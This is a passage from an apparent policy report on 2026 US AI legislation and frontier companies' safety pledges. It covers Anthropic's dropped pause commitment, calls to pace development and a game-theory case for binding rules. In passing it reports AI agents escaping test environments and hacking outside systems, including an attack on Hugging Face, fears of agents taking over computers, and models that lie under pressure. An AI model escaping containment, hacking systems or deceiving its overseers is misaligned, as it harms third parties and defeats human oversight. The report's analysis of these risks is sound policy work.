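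Those documents are guidance and speeches, and "controllable" is an ambiguous word in Chinese policy. It often means that the state controls a technology or that China doesn't depend on foreign suppliers for it. The compulsory checks on Chinese chatbots before public release focus on the chatbots' output, including on politics. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes Anthropic researcher Justin Curl's theory that the Communist Party worries less about AI safety than the United States does because the Party has stronger mechanisms of control. If so, Chinese leaders could be overconfident, because a government that can shut down a company may still be unable to correct its AI. Still, Chinese officials have described the danger in much the same terms as Bengio, which gives some reason to doubt the claim by some members of Congress that China would never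 agree to limits. Seth Moulton suggested at the 2025 hearing that countries might negotiate something like a Geneva Convention for the most extreme uses of AI.

### What the warnings changed

American politicians often name the incidents as their reason for acting. When the sponsors of SAFE AI released their outline, Jacobs said that companies were writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Beyer also cited recent incidents. But politicians often cite current news to support things they already wanted, and Beyer had been worried about AGI for years.

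The July attack can also explain at most part of lawmakers' interest in regulating frontier AI, which began before OpenAI's agents became famous. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed testing for loss of control ten months before the attack. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on 4 June (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), and the Kill Switch bill must have taken some time to write. Claude Mythos and the general progress of AI could have influenced the June draft, but the July attack could not.

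The bills became stricter afterwards. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers. The version Obernolte introduced in July included audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). By late November, Trahan's revision left states free to pass stronger laws, gave the government power to block models and added self-improvement to the list of catastrophic risks. However, by then the Democrats had won an election and Obernolte was no longer a sponsor. A Democrat who no longer has to satisfy a Republican partner would probably write a stronger bill even in an uneventful year.

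Voters had many reasons besides loss of control to want action on AI. WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. In October, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, told pollsters that AI was developing too fast (AP-NORC, "Most adults think AI is developing too fast", October 2026). In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (cited in Our World in Data, "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI", November 2026). But Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Even so, members of Congress will have noticed that campaign groups that favour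 AI safety did well and the industry's did badly.

The contents of the proposals help separate these causes, since different worries call for different remedies. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, answered the fear of unemployment with a plan for public service jobs. Somebody worried about hackers would want audits and prompt reports of break-ins. Neither worry explains why a bill would let officials limit the growth of an AI's capabilities or stop a company from automating its own research. Those provisions make sense mainly if the sponsors fear that people could lose control of AI, and they were missing from the bills of June and July. The sponsors were most likely responding to the companies' own reports in the autumn that AI was speeding up AI research, and to Coxon's warning about it, rather than to the attack on Hugging Face. If so, lawmakers were acting at least partly on an argument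 about what would happen next.

Support for a "kill switch" is harder to classify, because people might want one out of fear of hacking or of superintelligence, and voters can understand the idea immediately. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that handles most technology bills, said in October that he supported one for models that "go rogue". The LessWrong analysis had described him as interested in AGI only because of China, so he is one of the few powerful members who seem to have changed their position. He may have done so because of the incidents or because an election was four weeks away.

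Those explanations may be compatible. In New Mexico, legislators changed their votes when they learned what their constituents thought. An incident could influence legislators in the same way, by alarming voters, who then alarm their representatives. But Americans were uneasy about AI long before 2026. Pew Research Center surveys had found about half of them more concerned than excited about it every year since 2023, and Congress still passed nothing. If the incidents made a difference through voters, they probably did so by turning vague unease into an issue that candidates had to answer questions about. A poll that asked the same people about loss of control before and after July could have tested this.

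The record contains no vote by either house of Congress on a binding safety rule for frontier models. Until there is one, a member can support a kill switch in an interview without deciding how to respond when a company in their state says such a rule would help China.

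## What the leaders of AI companies have said and done

The heads of frontier AI developers already know what the control problem is, unlike many legislators. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, they employ many of the people who study the problem, and they hear about their models' misbehaviour before almost anyone else. If understanding the danger were enough to make people act on it, these companies should have acted first.

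### What experts asked for in 2023

In the spring of 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, surveyed experts on which precautions companies should take if they are trying to build AGI. It asked 92 people from AI companies, universities and non-profits how strongly they agreed with 50 practices, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports that, on average, 85% of respondents agreed that companies should adopt a given practice and fewer than 5% disagreed.

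Company staff were the most supportive, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. The published significance test overstates the certainty of this ranking because it treated every rating as independent, although each person gave about 45. Schuett and colleagues also chose respondents for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so those from companies may have been more cautious than the executives who decide when to release a model.

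Some of the 50 practices are now routine, but others hardly exist:

| Practice | Average rating in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | All five leading US developers have published policies that provide for it |
| Let outsiders audit models | 1.8 | Partial; the White House has told developers to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Tell a government before releasing a powerful model | 0.9 | Common but voluntary in the US and UK |
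| Let rival companies examine a model before release | 0.7 | Rare; OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025 |
| Avoid releasing a model far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 | No binding limit |
| Tell rival companies before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 | Not a general practice |

Nearly all the experts supported precautions that a company can take by itself, and companies have adopted many of those. Fewer supported measures that involve rivals or limit how large an advance one model can make, though these would matter most in a race. Telling rivals about a release was the only practice on the list without majority support, at about 42%.

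The list also included pausing development when a company finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. Most of the experts supported that too, and later in 2023 one company promised to do it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

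On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests had proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick capability tests, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but it couldn't show that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial didn't settle this, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company also said that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. In a statement that Firstpost reports, it also blamed "heightened competition".

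The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until its lead is gone. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

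Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that most worries people who write about AI races. Anthropic's policy in that situation is only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test doesn't apply if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes. Two months later its chief executive wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. That sounds close to the threshold. Anthropic writes and revises the definition and decides whether a model meets it, although the policy provides for outside reviewers who can publish their disagreements.

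Anthropic has had more criticism for this change than its rivals have had for similar clauses that they adopted earlier:

| Policy | What it said about holding back |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) | Treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them |
| Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | Would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, if Meta couldn't reduce the risk; had no category for loss of control |
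| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after publicly saying so |
| xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Covered loss of control, but would accept a model that lied just under half the time on a test of honesty under pressure |

Google DeepMind went further on loss of control in September 2025, when it expanded its safety framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to correct them or shut them down. But by spring 2026, none of the three companies whose heads had signed the extinction statement was promising to keep its strictest safeguards regardless of what its competitors did.

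### From a letter to a call for slower development

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began asking for outside help restraining themselves. On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

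Employees followed on 28 July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with 1,171 signatures. It says that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that work, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI itself endorsed the aim in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

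On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

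Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
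3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Evaluators inside a company can report how fast it is moving and whether it keeps its promises, but slowing it down requires further steps, which depend on other people.

Altman and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, backed the call the same day (Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Hassabis did too. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk's record is a reason not to give these endorsements too much weight. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and four months later he announced xAI.

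The first joint action came on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had taken little part in the earlier warnings, said the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

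The same day, OpenAI also announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and Altman said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time. According to Basu, the New York Times reported during Altman's speech that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

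In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block risky training. Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and he believes people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

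### The people who left, and a statement against Anthropic

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the public alarm by saying that he personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger was thus fairly close to Coxon on the size of the danger, but he stayed at the company.

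By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...", October 2026). Robinson's job gave him a good view of how the company handled evidence about its models. But two resignations can't show what most safety staff think, because satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying.

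Anthropic faced a broader attack on 18 November, the day before it first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

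Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* how varied the signatories were. Nate Soares of MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone, Steven Pinker thinks fears of an AI takeover are confused, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, wants AI to advance faster. They can't all object to Anthropic for the same reason. At least one signatory, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, runs a different AI company.

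Anthropic publicly announced and explained the largest change to its pledges, so the charge that it weakened them "quietly" is unfair in that case. The charge that it is racing is harder to answer. In his November essay, Amodei denies that the company's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Investors don't seem to have minded the statement or the danger. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares the next day, according to the Associated Press ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026).

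### When a binding rule changes a company's choice

Miller's argument about races explains why two countries might both rush when neither wants to. The same reasoning applies to companies, and a law can restrain all of them at once, which one company's promise can't do.

Suppose two companies each have a new model that could help build its successor. Each can wait 90 days for safety tests or go ahead at once. The invented numbers below are the value of each outcome to company A and company B, in that order, in billions of dollars. They include whatever each company expects to lose if something goes wrong.

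| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A goes ahead** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by going ahead and 8 by waiting. If B goes ahead, A gets 5 by going ahead and 3 by waiting. So A goes ahead either way, and so does B. Each gets 5, but each would have got 8 if both had waited.

Now suppose that a law imposes a penalty of 3 on any company that goes ahead:

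| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 3, 7 |
| **A goes ahead** | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

Waiting is now better for each company whatever the other does. Each is better off by 3 than it was without the law, and neither pays the penalty.

The penalty has to exceed 2 to have this effect. An accord enforced only by embarrassment will change nothing if the embarrassment amounts to a penalty of 1. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty must exceed 8, so embedded evaluators could make a moderate fine work by catching more of them. If the law binds A but not B, A waits and gets 3 while B goes ahead and gets 10. American companies make this argument about China, which is reasonable if Chinese companies are close enough behind to take advantage.

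A leader in this position could sincerely ask for a rule and still refuse to follow it alone. A leader who cares only about money could do the same, because both companies earn more under the law. We can therefore infer little about leaders' motives from their calls for regulation.

### Four explanations for the gap

The companies explain their conduct by citing competition, and much of the evidence is consistent with this. Their policies mention rivals, their employees describe the pressure, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise. Some agreements to slow down might also be illegal. Amodei says some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

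But companies can be more cautious than this explanation implies. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release in April 2026 and still went on to hold a record share sale. It also reported that the stricter safeguards it introduced in 2025 had been feasible at a reasonable cost. If the New York Times is right about the warnings inside OpenAI, competition may explain why executives didn't want to delay a model. But it is a poor excuse for weak barriers around a model during testing, because a break-in at another company is expensive for the developer too.

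Leaders may also believe that the world is safer with their company in the race. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Some independent evidence supports the general idea. After Anthropic published its safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to write policies of this kind.

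A company that sets a good example on safety also adds to the race to build more capable AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into both a race on safety and a race on capabilities, and that this is a bad trade if its standards are still far too low. Suppose that Anthropic's example cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but the competition it adds raises the chance to 11%. Its safety work would have helped, but the world would still be worse off. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so its leaders can go on believing the more favorable estimate of its effect.

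The industry's history is some reason to distrust that belief. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each time, people who distrusted the existing developers created another one. Bengio has made a similar criticism of individual employees, and urged those who care most about safety to leave ("If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", October 2026). If they do, the people who remain may be less likely to object to a dangerous decision.

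A less charitable explanation is that the warnings are good for business. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). Karpf (2026) made a related point from the other side of politics in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that competition was producing a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, and he did not want the industry to police itself.

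The best evidence for Sacks is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the bill would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this reply missed the main objection, which is that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept.

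Amodei's later position is harder to explain as regulatory capture. In November he wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect companies from being sued. A company using safety rules to protect itself would want the opposite on both points. He may have changed his mind because of the criticism, though, and an essay doesn't commit his company's lobbyists to anything. The proposed audits and resident evaluators would burden a small company more than a large one, while the proposed compulsory wait before using a stronger model would probably hurt the leader most, because the others could use the time to catch up.

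Many of the warnings also came before there was much to gain from making them. Amodei was writing about accidents in AI systems in 2016, before anyone sold chatbots that governments might want to regulate. Coxon and Robinson gave up their jobs. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, but this is poor evidence for either side. A company that sells shares can be sued for leaving out a serious risk, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include the warning whatever its leaders believed.

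Finally, the leaders may disagree about the risk. This is the most natural explanation for Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement and whose lobbyists spent 2024 arguing against strict rules. It fits less well for the three companies whose heads did sign, though people who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about how hard it is to remove. Amodei thinks that careful work can make the risks "very small", while Soares thinks that no amount of care would be enough with current methods. If Amodei is right, his conduct is fairly consistent, because a careful company at the front of the race is an asset, but it is reckless if Soares is right.

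None of the four explanations can account for the whole pattern. The founders' belief that they would be a good influence best explains why people worried about AI started these companies, and competition best explains why the companies won't stop on their own. Commercial motives probably affect which rules they ask for more than whether they warn about the risks. A binding rule would deal with the problems described by the first, third and fourth explanations without anyone having to find out what Amodei or Altman really believes, as long as the companies had not written it themselves.

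### Whether people should stay in charge

In late November the leaders also began to argue about whether people should stay in control of AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Altman argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

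Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Newsweek, "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI", November 2026). He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

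Wang and Altman had an obvious interest in embarrassing a competitor that had just raised a great deal of money on its reputation for responsibility. Still, the question matters for the control problem. Most discussion of loss of control is about systems that escape or resist correction, but people could also give up control voluntarily. If they couldn't take it back, the result would be much the same.

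Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car, but less clear for a company or ministry that delegates thousands of separate tasks until nobody on staff can do or check the work. All of these companies sell agents that need less and less supervision. To show what they mean by keeping people in charge, their leaders could name decisions that they won't sell an AI system to make.
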